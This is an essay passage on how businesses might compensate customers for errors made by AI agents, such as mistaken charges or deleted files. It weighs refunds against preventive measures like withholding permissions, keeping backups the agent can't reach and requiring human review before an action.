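None of these arrangements guarantees repayment to everyone harmed by an agent's mistake. A business can make a simpler promise, such as to refund any charge its agent makes in error. A customer might then let the agent handle her account even if she doesn't think the agent is especially reliable. She would be trusting the business, and only for as long as it paid the refunds.

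A promise to compensate customers is worth most when the loss is easy to value and prove, as with a duplicate charge of $60. Payment also has to come quickly, because a person who misses her rent over a mistaken charge may lose far more than the amount charged. It helps if the party that pays can prevent the error, as British banks can with transfer fraud. A shop has less power to fix its supplier's faulty model, though their contract may pass the cost back to the supplier.

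Money is a poorer remedy when the loss is not mainly financial, as with the passenger's injured hand in the lift example. A court can award damages for a leaked diagnosis or a false accusation, but people will still know the diagnosis or remember the accusation. If an agent deletes the only copy of an author's manuscript, the author may get a refund for the software but will still have lost the manuscript. Compensation also does little for someone who misses a funeral because an agent cancelled her flight. It is better to prevent such losses by withholding the permission, keeping a copy the agent can't reach, or holding the action until someone has checked it.
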